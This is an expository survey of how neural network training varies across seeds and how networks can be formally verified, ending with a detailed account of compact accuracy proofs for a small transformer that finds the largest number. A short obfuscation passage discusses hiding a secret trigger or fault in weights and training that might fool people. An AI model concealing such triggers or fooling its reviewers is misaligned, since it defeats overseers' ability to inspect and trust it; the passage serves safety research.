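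Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights. They replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights and retrained the model 80 times on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group of models scored close to 0% because they could not answer in the right format, and another scored at least 25%, the rate for guessing. The training losses of the 80 models formed a single smooth cluster rather than two. Models three times the size all learned the format from the same mixture. Repeating only part of the training may understate or overstate how much the results of complete retraining would vary.

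Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause in the Pythia models. In one of their tests, a model sees a sequence, then the same sequence without its last token, and has to supply that token. Some seeds of the smaller models never learned to do this. At 160 million and 410 million weights, all ten seeds learned it, though at different points in training. The researchers took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the ability appeared and inserted them into the version saved just before. This closed most of the performance gap between the two versions, so where the heads attend accounts for much of that gap. The evidence comes from single prompts for elementary tasks, in models with under a billion weights.

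Another of their tasks requires a model to predict "Mary" at the end of a sentence in which John gives something to Mary. A circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small is one of the best-known results in mechanistic interpretability. But Baherwani and colleagues report that models of about this size often lack the ability in most seeds, and those seeds have no such behaviour for a circuit to explain. *Position* (2026), which calls for more research on how training shapes models, notes that researchers who identify a circuit in GPT-2 Small typically do not know whether it exists in another seed.

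### Evidence that separate models converge

Models that give different answers can still share some of their parts. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared every pair of neurons across five seeds of GPT-2 on 100 million tokens. Between 1% and 5% of neurons were universal, meaning they consistently responded to the same inputs as a neuron in another model, and most of these had a clear interpretation. A follow-up study of five models, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), reports that more than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next stage of training, and that disabling them made predictions significantly worse. Non-universal neurons have no close individual match, although groups of neurons may carry the same information in different models.

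Attention heads match better, but not in every layer. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) compared heads by where they attend, since symmetries make the individual entries of their matrices meaningless. It measured each head's stability by finding the most similar head in the same layer of each retrained model and averaging the similarities. In a model with eight layers, this average fell from 1.0 (identical attention) in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again towards the end. In the deeper layers, the less stable heads tended to be more important than the others in their layer. Penalizing large weights during training made the heads much more stable.

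*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) adds up the attention that each part of a text receives instead of comparing single attention heads. Each Pythia model's totals correlated with the average of the other nine seeds at 0.78 for the smallest size and about 0.94 for the largest. Comparing two models directly would give lower figures, because averaging removes the peculiarities of single models. In a comparison of 67 models, agreement was 0.86 with the average of the rest but 0.75 between pairs. Agreement among Pythia models fell from 0.83 on real text to 0.60 on random tokens, though the random texts differed in length, which may explain part of the drop.

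*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, even some on images and others on text, are converging on one shared representation of the world, and that larger models are closer to it. If so, differences between seeds might shrink as models grow.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) explains the measure behind the main evidence. For a given input, it finds the k inputs that each of the two models represents most similarly to it, and counts how many are on both lists. For "dog" and k = 3, one model's list might be wolf, fox and cat, and the other's wolf, fox and bear, so the overlap is two thirds.

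### Problems with measuring similarity

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) identifies two reasons why larger models can look more similar than they are. Similarity scores for unrelated representations depend on how wide the representations are. Deeper models also have more layers to compare, so the highest score among them tends to be higher by chance. To correct for both, the researchers shuffled the inputs, so that one model's representation of "dog" might be paired with the other's representation of "bridge", and measured how much similarity remained. After this correction, the evidence that models converge in their overall geometry largely disappeared, but the overlap between lists of nearest neighbours still increased with model size.

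*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the measures differ in what they compare, as well as in whether they cover only near neighbours or all inputs. It argues that models converge in structure rather than geometry. For example, three inputs at positions 0, 1 and 3 on a line have the same nearest neighbours as three inputs at 0, 1 and 300, so two models could match perfectly on neighbours even though some distances differ by a factor of a hundred.

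For many purposes, agreement about neighbours is enough. A researcher who knows what is similar to "dog" in one model can make a good guess about what is similar to it in another. But proofs usually need sizes and distances, because they have to show that the unexplained parts of a network cannot move an output across a decision boundary.

### Carrying a guarantee over to another seed

The proof about the earlier network with 20 input bits can fail for a network trained from a second seed. The second network could rely on the same three bits and do just as well on every test, but have weights on the other 17 bits that are large enough to break the proof. Checking whether the proof still works requires reading those 170 weights and the ten output weights, and running the second network eight times.

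A guarantee could also carry over from one network to the other if someone proved that the two rarely disagree. If the first network is at least 90% accurate and the second gives a different answer on at most 7% of the same inputs, the second must be at least 83% accurate. The 93.1% agreement that McCoy and colleagues measured is not such a limit, because it is an average over pairs of networks on a sample of ordinary sentences. Proving a limit over all inputs requires analysing two networks instead of one.

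Testing many seeds also does not establish how the next one will behave. All ten seeds of the largest Pythia model completed the repeated sequence, but this result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26% among future seeds.

The method of proof may be easier to reuse than its result. Gross and colleagues' 151 networks found the largest number in much the same way, so one style of proof can suit them all, but the accuracy it guarantees depends on each network's weights.

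## Why expressive networks resist short summaries

Each trained network needs its own proof because one architecture can represent a huge range of functions. Much of this range comes from stacking layers. The following layer folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half and stretches it back to its original length:

T(x) = 2 × ReLU(x) − 4 × ReLU(x − 0.5)

Consider a layer of two neurons whose output rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and then falls in a straight line back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Its graph has two straight pieces. Each piece covers the whole interval from 0 to 1, so feeding the output into a second copy of the layer turns each piece into two. For x = 0.3, the first layer gives 0.6 and the second gives 0.8. After k layers there are 2^k pieces, so twenty layers produce 1,048,576 pieces with only 40 neurons. A network with a single hidden layer would need at least 1,048,575 neurons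 to produce as many, because each neuron adds at most one crease.

A list of the pieces would be far longer than a list of the weights. However, the folding network has a very short description, "fold in half 20 times", because its layers are identical. If every layer folded at a different point, the description would need 20 numbers, each accurate enough that its error stays small even after doubling in each later layer.

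Ordinary networks have far fewer linear pieces than the maximum possible. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, counted activation regions, which are groups of inputs that switch on the same neurons. Within each region, the output is a linear function of the input. The maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth, but Hanin and Rolnick proved a much lower limit on the average number in networks with random starting weights. The number also stayed small throughout training, even on tasks where more regions would have helped.

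Even so, a network with many inputs can have a great many regions. A single hidden layer of 100 neurons with typical weights divides a two-dimensional input space into 5,051 regions and a ten-dimensional one into about 19 trillion. Image classifiers have hundreds or thousands of inputs.

### Networks that memorize random labels

The number of pieces is a poor guide to how long a description has to be, as the folding network shows. Zhang and colleagues' experiment gives a better one. Their network memorized random labels for 50,000 images, each with ten possible labels. There are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to label these images, and far fewer short descriptions. A typical labelling takes about 166,000 bits to describe (50,000 × log₂10), and fewer than one in a thousand has a description even ten bits shorter. So an explanation that predicts such a network's answers on its training images will almost always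 contain about as much information as the list of labels.

The network's 1.6 million weights take up roughly 50 million bits at 32 bits each. A lookup table is about 300 times shorter, but it can't be used to predict what the network would do with a new image.

The experiment covered only a few random labellings. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n different inputs of d numbers each. The first layer projects the inputs onto a line so that no two land on the same point, and one neuron starts to activate just before each point. Setting the output weights from left to right then corrects the output at each point without changing it at earlier points.

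The architecture alone puts almost no limits on the answers a network can give on its training images. However, a network trained on true labels may have a much shorter description, because it can use regularities in real images.

### Layers that do not merge

*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses a comparison to show why layers with ReLU are hard to compress. Multiplying a number by 2 and then by 3 is the same as multiplying it by 6. Similarly, k matrices of size m × m, applied one after another, combine into a single matrix with m² entries. With a ReLU after each matrix, they generally don't combine, and all km² weights can affect the result. For ten layers of width 512, that is 2.6 million numbers instead of 262,144.

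Yip and colleagues describe the expressivity of MLP layers as a large "attack surface". If an explanation describes a layer's inputs and outputs but not how the layer computes one from the other, someone could change the layer's behaviour on some inputs without contradicting the explanation.

The figure of km² is an upper limit. A ReLU that is on for every input of interest has no effect, and if that is true of all the ReLUs between two matrices, the matrices merge into one. This is rare over a network's whole input range but common near a single input, where most verification tools work.

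### Writing a logic formula as a network

Some networks are hard to verify however cleverly anyone goes about it. The standard argument starts with 3-SAT, a problem about logic formulas such as

(x or y or not z) and (not x or not y or z)

Each bracket is a clause, and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(z − x − y) is 1 when the first clause is false and 0 otherwise. ReLU(x + y − z − 1) does the same for the second clause. The network

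output = 1 − ReLU(z − x − y) − ReLU(x + y − z − 1)

gives 1 if both clauses are true and 0 if either is false. A longer formula needs one neuron per clause, and its network has a positive output on some input exactly when the formula has a solution.

If the inputs can be any numbers between 0 and 1, setting every variable to 0.5 makes all the clause neurons zero, whether or not the formula has a solution. To correct for this, the network can subtract a penalty for each variable, equal to the number of clauses times (ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)). The penalty is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. It is large enough that rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so a positive output again means that the formula has a solution.

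NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning that the proof's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Every problem in NP translates into 3-SAT, and 3-SAT translates into the question of whether a network's output is ever positive. This question is therefore NP-hard: a fast method that answered it for every network would solve every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

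### Proofs that something never happens

If a network's output can be positive, a single input proves it, and anyone can check the proof by running the network once. Proving that the output is never positive is harder, because no single input is enough.

Suppose every true claim that a ReLU network's output is never positive had a short proof that a computer could check quickly. Then every formula without a solution would have a short proof that it has none, since anyone could translate the formula into a network and prove that the network's output is never positive. Every problem in coNP, the class of problems for which a "no" has a short proof, translates into the question of whether some formula has no solution. So every problem in coNP would also be in NP, and the two classes would be equal. Most complexity theorists believe they are different, though nobody has proved it.

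If they are right, some networks never produce a positive output but have no short proof of this. Better interpretability research or more capable AI could not change that. Any method for writing compact proofs of such claims would therefore fail on some networks.

The argument applies to claims that allow no exceptions. It doesn't rule out short proofs that a network is, say, at least 90% accurate, because a network that fails on one input in a million easily meets that standard.

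### Obfuscation

Sometimes a short explanation exists but nobody can find it. Renumbering and rescaling neurons makes a network's structure harder to see, but anyone can undo this by sorting the neurons and fixing their scale. Cryptographers study ways to scramble a program so that nobody can feasibly unscramble it.

The main version is indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program without changing what it computes. If two programs have the same length and compute the same function, nobody with realistic computing power can tell which one a scrambled version came from. For example, Sun and Toneva's transformers checked for repeated numbers by either sorting or counting. If a sorting program and a counting program had the same length and always gave the same answers, obfuscation would hide which one a scrambled copy came from.

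A researcher at the Alignment Research Center writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that most cryptographers believe this kind of obfuscation is possible. If someone scrambled a model's weights this way, standard mechanistic analysis would be "hopeless in the worst case". In the 20-bit network, seventeen weights of 1 revealed the hidden fault. With many more input bits and a secret trigger, obfuscation could hide a similar fault from anyone reading the weights.

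There is no obvious reason for ordinary training to scramble a network this thoroughly. The researcher worries that training optimizes weights heavily to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them. To address this, the center proposes watching structure form during training.

### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changed

NP-hardness doesn't establish how much time verification takes. Researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999, for more precise limits. The hypothesis is that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

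In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT in about 2^(C n log log n / √log n) steps for some constant C, and this exponent eventually falls below cn for every c > 0. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a second refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered. Both companies produced computer-checked proofs.

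The running-time limits in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025), last revised a few weeks before the refutation, are among the results affected. The paper starts from a simple way to verify a ReLU network over all inputs. The creases of the first layer divide the input space into regions, and the creases of each later layer divide these further. The network is linear within each final region, so a standard method called linear programming can find its largest output there. With d inputs and L hidden layers of n neurons each, there are up to roughly n^(Ld) regions to check. The layer of 100 neurons described earlier would require up to 5,051 linear programs with two inputs and about 19 trillion with ten.

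Froese and colleagues used a graph problem to find out whether a much faster method is possible when there are few inputs. Each node has one of k colours, and the task is to find k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to one another. They turned every such graph into a network with k inputs and one hidden layer. The network's largest output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the graph contains such a group, and at least 1 less if it does not. For three colours, the largest output is 6 if there is a suitable triangle and at most 5 otherwise. They numbered the nodes so that every pair has a different sum, so the sum of two inputs identifies a connection.

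If the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, the exponent in the time needed to find such a group must grow in proportion to k. The exponent for verification would then have to grow in proportion to the number of inputs, and Froese and colleagues concluded that checking every region is essentially optimal. They derived similar limits for growing depth and for computing how steeply a network's output can change.

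All of these time limits have lost their support, but they may still be true because, as Fortnow notes, a false hypothesis can have true consequences. The new algorithm also doesn't automatically speed up other NP problems, because translating them into 3-SAT can add so many variables that the advantage disappears.

The NP-hardness results still hold because they never depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Froese and colleagues' proof also holds. It shows that verification is at least as hard as the problems in the class W[1] when the number of inputs is treated separately from the size of the network. For problems this hard, researchers expect that no algorithm can keep the exponent in its running time fixed as the number of inputs grows. This expectation depends on the unproved assumption that FPT ≠ W[1]. Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis removes one reason to believe that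 assumption but doesn't show that it is false.

Researchers have begun to rebuild other limits on weaker assumptions. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) surveys the limits that this assumption can recover and proves seven for problems about graphs and collections of sets. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) turns to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a still-plausible assumption that Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990.

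The refutation has no practical effect on verification tools. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

### Trained networks are not worst cases

Hardness results concern the worst network of a given size, and the networks in these arguments are contrived. Even if a problem is NP-hard, a method could still solve it quickly for every network that people train. Gross and colleagues, for example, succeeded in writing proofs for trained networks that pick the largest number, though only for small ones.

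Hard networks do not need finely tuned weights, so a little randomness does not make them easy to verify. The network built from a logic formula has an output that reaches 1 if the formula has a solution and never rises above 0 otherwise. If the changes to the weights are small enough, checking whether the output exceeds 0.5 still reveals whether a solution exists. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about noise. If trained networks are easier to verify, the more likely reason is that training gives them a simpler structure.

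Verification tools have had most success with a narrower question, local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at an input if its answer stays the same whenever each input number changes by at most some small amount ε. The two-neuron network from earlier shows how a tool can prove this:

h₁ = ReLU(2a − b + 1), h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 3)

output = 4h₁ − 5h₂ + 1

Suppose a positive output means "yes". At a = 3 and b = 2, the output is 11. If a and b can each change by up to 0.1, the number inside the first ReLU stays between 4.7 and 5.3, and that inside the second stays between 1.8 and 2.2. Both neurons stay on, so the layers merge into 3a − 9b + 20. This is always between 9.8 and 12.2, which proves the answer is "yes" for the infinitely many inputs in that small square.

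If a and b can change by up to 2, either neuron might switch off. The tool then calculates separate bounds for the cases where an undecided neuron is on and where it is off. It splits a case further only if the bounds don't settle it. This method, called branch and bound, works well when few neurons are undecided. With 20 undecided neurons, there can be over a million cases.

### The 2026 verification competition

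*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest annual comparison of these tools. Each task consists of a network, a property to prove or disprove, and a time limit. A typical task is to decide whether a classifier of handwritten digits is locally robust at one image. The time limits for a set of related tasks can total at most six hours, enough for, say, 100 tasks of 3.6 minutes each.

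The competition's organizers ranked 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, encloses each network's output between linear functions and uses branch and bound when these are too loose. It was entered in every set of tasks and handles many kinds of networks, including transformers. The tasks went well beyond toy networks and included the image classifier VGG16 and a transformer for images.

A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and running out of time scores zero. The organizers generally don't know the right answers in advance. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply an input that causes it, and the organizers run the network on that input. They have no equally simple way to check a tool's claim that a property always holds, so the claim stands unless another tool finds a counterexample.

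Rounding also causes trouble, because tools usually treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers when they run it. In earlier years, the organizers tolerated small violations of a task's constraints, so two contradictory answers could in principle both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample that works only with an output tolerance of 0.0001 still earns full points but no longer overrules another tool's proof.

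### Verified explanations of single predictions

The same tools can identify which parts of an input a prediction depends on. An abductive explanation is a set of input features, such as pixels, that guarantees the prediction when held fixed, however the other features vary within the allowed range. The basic method starts with every feature fixed and tries to free them one at a time. It frees a feature if the verifier proves that varying it together with those already freed can't change the prediction. Otherwise, the feature stays in the explanation.

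*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) illustrates a weakness of this method with a small breast cancer classifier that has nine input features. The verifier found that features 1 to 5 and feature 8 could vary. It found a counterexample for feature 6 and ran out of time on features 7 and 9. The explanation therefore consisted of features 6, 7 and 9, although 7 and 9 were included only because of the time limit.

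One proposed method keeps undecided features in a separate group and lets them vary in later checks. In the example, allowing these extra changes produced counterexamples for features 8 and 9 as well as 6, and left only feature 7 undecided. On an image classifier with about 230,000 ReLUs, the basic method's explanation for one digit covered so much of the image that it was hardly informative. The new method picked out a small group of pixels that could turn the digit into another. This classifier came from research on training networks to be provably robust, so an ordinary network of the same size could be harder to verify.

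*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) releases many features at once. Two features can each be irrelevant alone but matter together. For example, if a classifier answers "yes" when either of two bits is 1, and both are 1, changing one bit has no effect but changing both does. *FAME* therefore uses linear bounds to add up the most that each released feature could contribute. If the total cannot change the prediction, all of them can vary together. The 17 stray bits in the 20-bit network were handled with the same kind of calculation. *FAME* gave the first explanations of this type for a ResNet on CIFAR-10.

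Even these guaranteed explanations are not unique. Boumazouza and colleagues give an example in which fixing features 2 and 3 together guarantees the prediction, but fixing either one alone does not. Fixing feature 1 alone also guarantees it. Both explanations are correct, and neither contains an unnecessary feature.

### Why local proofs do not add up to a global one

A robustness proof covers only the inputs close to one example. For an image of 28 × 28 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, the inputs that differ from it by no more than 0.1 at any pixel make up at most about one part in 10⁵⁴⁸ of all possible inputs. The rest is mostly noise, but it includes nearly every digit that anyone will write. A researcher can estimate how often robustness holds by testing it at many randomly chosen images, but this again relies on sampling.

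Local robustness can't be proven at every possible input, because any image classifier that gives more than one answer has a border between answers, and an input close enough to that border can cross it after an arbitrarily small change. Local robustness also means only that the answer stays the same under small changes, even if it is wrong. Proving a bound on accuracy requires a description of the correct answer for every input, which is easy to write for finding the largest of several numbers but not for recognizing a handwritten digit.

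## Proving the accuracy of a transformer that finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues tested whether understanding a network makes it possible to prove its accuracy with less computation than checking every input. They used the task of finding the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, which is easy to define and has only 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. A small network can process all of them, so researchers can compare a proved accuracy bound with the true accuracy.

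The 151 transformers, one per random seed, each have one attention layer with a single head, no MLP layers and 8,320 weights. Training used 384,000 random inputs per network, less than 2.5% of all possible inputs, and took under an hour on one processor. On average, the networks answer 99.92% of all possible inputs correctly.

### Three paths to the answer

Each number is a token, which the network represents as a list of 32 values. It adds a second list that depends on the token's position. At the last position, it computes a score for each of the 64 possible answers and picks the answer with the highest score. Gross and colleagues call the last token the query token.

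Because there are no MLP layers, the scores are a sum of separate contributions:

scores = direct effect of the query token + sum over the four tokens of (attention to the token × what the token adds when attended to)

The QK circuit uses the matrices W_Q and W_K to determine how much attention each token gets. The OV circuit determines how much an attended token adds to the score of each answer. The direct path carries the query token to the output without going through the attention head.

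Multiplying the matrices along a path gives a table with 64 rows and 64 columns. In the QK table, for example, the entry in row 7, column 45 is the attention score for query token 7 and attended token 45. Two smaller tables hold the effects of position. The QK table depends on W_Q and W_K only through their product, so it is easier to compare across seeds than W_Q and W_K are.

### Attending to the largest token and copying it

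Gross and colleagues studied one network closely, then took the same measurements on all 151. The attention score rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in the attended token, almost regardless of the query token. The head exponentiates these scores, so each increase of 1 multiplies a token's weight by e^1.24, or about 3.5. For the input 12, 50, 49, 20, the 50 gets about 77% of the attention and the 49 gets nearly all the rest. If the 49 were a 47, the 50 would get about 98%.

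The OV circuit then copies the token the head attends to. An attended token raises the score of its own number by about 22 more than it raises the average score of the others. Copying is unreliable for tokens up to about 6, but this has little effect on accuracy because all four numbers are that small in only 2,401 of the 16.8 million inputs.

Position and the direct path have little effect. Setting the effect of position on attention to zero changed the average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%.

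### A program and an argument

"Attend to the largest token and copy it" is a good description, but it doesn't tell us how often the network fails. To get a guarantee, Gross and colleagues write proofs with two parts. The first is a program C that takes a network's weights and computes a number. The second is a mathematical argument Q that for every network with this architecture,

C(weights) ≤ true accuracy

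Running C on a particular network gives a bound on that network's accuracy. The length of the proof is the number of operations that C performs. Q adds little to this length because it is much shorter than even a list of the weights.

In a brute-force proof, C returns the share of inputs the network gets right. The two sides are then equal by definition, so Q is trivial.

Q doesn't assume that the network works as the explanation describes. If someone ran C on a network that finds the largest number in a completely different way, the result would still be a valid bound, though probably a low one. The explanation only helps researchers design a program that takes little compute and is likely to return a high bound.

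The proofs are not fully rigorous. Q ignores rounding, which Gross and colleagues leave to future work. They also only sketch proofs for some of the theorems used by their least compute-intensive programs.

### Pessimal ablation

Researchers often test an explanation by ablation. They replace the parts of the network that the explanation treats as unimportant with zeros, averages or values from other inputs, and check whether the network still works. Setting the effect of position to zero was an ablation. It shows that the altered network is accurate, but the original could still fail on inputs where position matters.

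Gross and colleagues instead use "pessimal ablation", which sets each unexplained part to the value that does the most harm. If the answer is right even then, it must also be right in the original network. Suppose the correct answer is 5 points ahead before position is taken into account, and position can change this lead by anything from −0.4 to +0.3. C subtracts 0.4 and gets a lead of 4.6, without checking which token is where. If the initial lead were only 0.2, C would have to count the input as a failure, even if the actual positions did no harm.

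### Checking 179,000 cases instead of 16.8 million

The attention head outputs a weighted average over the tokens, so its output is never worse than if all the attention went to the most harmful token. Assuming this worst case gives a lower bound on accuracy of 0%, because a network that ignores the largest token can't find it.

Gross and colleagues get a better bound by fixing the largest token and the query token and varying only the others. They prove that the worst case always occurs when the other tokens are all the same. For the input 12, 45, 30, 7, the largest token is 45 and the query token is 7. C checks 45 and 7 with two 12s, and then with two 30s. If the network passes both checks, it must also be right on the original input.

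C also checks only two extremes instead of every order of the tokens. The other tokens are in the positions that attract the most attention in the first, and the least in the second.

There are 45 tokens smaller than 45, and the 45 can be in any of three positions, so 3 × 45² = 6,075 inputs contain a single 45 and end in 7. If 44 of the smaller tokens pass the check with two copies and one fails, C counts 3 × 44² = 5,808 of these inputs as correct. The one failed check removes 267 inputs from the guarantee, although the network may get most of them right.

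C checks about 179,000 combinations of largest token, query token, other token and number of copies. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. The proof takes about 2²⁵ operations and establishes an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. Much of the missing 4.6 percentage points comes from adding up worst cases that can't all happen at once. For example, C adds the most harmful effect of each path even when the paths favour different wrong answers.

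Gross and colleagues estimate that brute force takes 2⁴⁷ operations. This looks too high, since running a network of this size on four tokens should take about 2¹⁶ operations, or 2⁴⁰ for all the inputs. The cubic proof takes 2²⁵ operations, about 33,000 times fewer than even this lower count. That many operations would be enough to run the network on only 0.003% of inputs.

The same method can also provide guarantees for other input distributions. C computes which groups of inputs pass, so if some inputs are more common in practice, it only has to weight the groups differently.

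### Checking pairs of tokens

A proof that takes less computation can't check every combination of three tokens, so Gross and colleagues rely more heavily on their explanation. A token's share of attention shrinks by a factor of 3.4 with each step below the largest token, so exactly which token it is soon stops mattering.

In the network studied most closely, a token that isn't the largest can typically favour a wrong answer by up to about 43 points. Because such a token gets less attention than the largest, this maximum falls to about 13 points for a token one step below the largest, 1.1 for three steps and 0.3 for four. Copying the largest token usually puts the right answer at least 7 points ahead, so only tokens very close to the largest pose a serious risk of a wrong answer.

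C therefore uses a gap g, usually between 1 and 5, and treats all tokens at least g below the largest as a single group. It assumes that each one receives as much attention and does as much harm as any token in the group. If another token is within less than g of the largest, C counts the input as wrong, which happens for about 6.9% of inputs.

The best gap depends on the largest token, the query token and the number of other tokens. The simplest way to find all the gaps takes longer than brute force, but this search is not part of the proof. The proof only has to list the gaps and check that they work.

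C also needs a fast way to combine the paths. The direct path depends on the query token and the answer, while copying depends on the largest token and the answer. Adding them for every combination takes 64³ = 262,144 sums. Finding the worst value in each table separately is much faster, but those two values may belong to different answers.

The "mean+diff trick" reduces this error. The following made-up numbers show the correct answer's lead over two wrong answers. One part of the lead comes from the direct path and depends on the query token (A or B). The other part comes from copying and depends on the largest token (C or D).

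| Wrong answer | Direct path, A | Direct path, B | Direct path, average | Copying, C | Copying, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 12 | 11 | −8 | −7 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |

The smallest total lead is 2, so the network is always right. Adding the separate minimums of the two parts gives 0 + (−8) = −8, which is too low to prove this. The 0 comes from the second wrong answer and the −8 from the first.

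Adding the direct path's average to the copying values before taking the minimum gives 3 and 4 for the first wrong answer and 2.5 and 4.5 for the second, so the minimum is 2.5. The direct path falls below its average by at most 1, so the lead is at least 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, which is enough to prove that the network is right.

The trick works because the direct path varies much more between answers than between query tokens. If the path depended heavily on the query token, subtracting the largest shortfall could make the bound worse. In the real networks, the sub-cubic proof takes about 2²¹ operations and proves an average accuracy of 70.2%. Without the trick, the proof establishes only 34.9% with about the same number of operations.

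### Cruder variants

Gross and colleagues tried 100 variants of the sub-cubic proof, many of which avoid multiplying out the full QK table. Attention hardly depends on the query token, so the table's rows are nearly identical and a rank-one table approximates it well. Every row of a rank-one table is a multiple of the same list, so 64 + 64 numbers describe all 4,096 entries.

Singular values measure how good the approximation is. A table can be split into rank-one tables of decreasing strength, and each singular value is the strength of one of them. For the QK table, the first is about 7,800 and the second is about 13. The difficult part is proving a limit on the approximation's error without computing the full table.

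| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy bound |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% (exact) |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Rank-one attention, best limit on the error | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Rank-one attention, limit from singular values only | 2²² | 28.4% |
| Rank-one attention, cheapest limit | 2²¹ | 31.6% |
| Cheapest limits for attention and the direct path | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

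Some variants of the proof give vacuous bounds. One that uses only singular values for the direct path guarantees correct outputs on just 0.0003% of inputs, or about 57 of the 16.8 million.

The cruder variants save almost no computation on networks this small, but the computation they need to check attention and the direct path grows more slowly with vocabulary size. However, Gross and colleagues found no way to avoid multiplying out the OV table, so the computation for the whole proof still grows with the square of the vocabulary size.

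### Unexplained dimensionality

Gross and colleagues measure how much understanding a proof uses by counting its unexplained dimensions. These are the values someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour if they knew only the structure that the proof relies on. For example, a function that assigns two numbers to each of 64 tokens has 128 dimensions.

Brute force uses no structure, so each of the 64⁴ inputs has 64 unknown scores, for a total of 64⁵, or about a billion, unexplained dimensions. The cubic proof uses the split into paths, which leaves only the 12,800 entries of the three large tables and the two small ones unexplained. Using rank-one attention reduces this number to about 4,000 to 8,000.

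These figures describe the range of functions a proof has to allow for, which can be much larger than the range the network can represent. The network has 8,320 weights, fewer than the number of unexplained dimensions in the cubic proof.

Across all the proofs, those with fewer unexplained dimensions tend to be shorter. This is partly true by construction, because C must process every unexplained value at least once. The pattern also comes mostly from the large differences between brute force, the cubic proof and the rest. Among the sub-cubic variants, proofs with half as many unexplained dimensions are no shorter.

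### Does a more faithful explanation give a tighter bound?

Across all the proofs, those that use the most understanding have the worst bounds. Gross and colleagues attribute this to compression, since a shorter proof leaves out more detail. So they test whether faithfulness helps by comparing proofs of about the same length.

Gross and colleagues ran the same program on all 151 networks. The first singular value of the QK table is on average 620 times the second, with a standard deviation of 130 across networks. The rank-one approximation is more faithful when this ratio is higher, and they found that networks with a higher ratio tend to get better bounds. The trend is clearest for the variant that uses singular values to limit the error, where the ratio accounts for 41% of the variation in the bound (R² = 0.41). For other input lengths and vocabulary sizes, the figure is between 22% and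 42%.

This is fairly weak evidence. The program limits the error using the largest singular value left after the rank-one approximation, which is essentially the table's second singular value, so a smaller second singular value improves the bound almost automatically. The effect is also small, since on the fitted line a ratio higher by 130 corresponds to a bound only about 2.6 percentage points higher.

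The mean+diff trick is better evidence that understanding the networks helps. It uses the fact that their direct path barely depends on the query token, and it doubles the bound with about the same amount of computation.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation. A verifier program takes the weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case bound. The bound measures the explanation's accuracy, and the computation needed to prove the bound measures the explanation's simplicity. Comparing proofs can also reveal a network's properties. For instance, if subtracting an average improves the bound a lot, the tokens must share a component that affects the output. However, Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

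### Small errors that multiply

The rank-one approximation of the QK table is very accurate, but proving this with little computation is hard. The table is the product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues remove the strongest one or two rank-one parts of each matrix, which they can handle exactly. The remainders look like noise, and their product is the error that C has to bound.

In the network they studied most closely, the true error changes the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. Increasing a token by 1 changes its score by about 7, so the error is at most about a quarter of that change.

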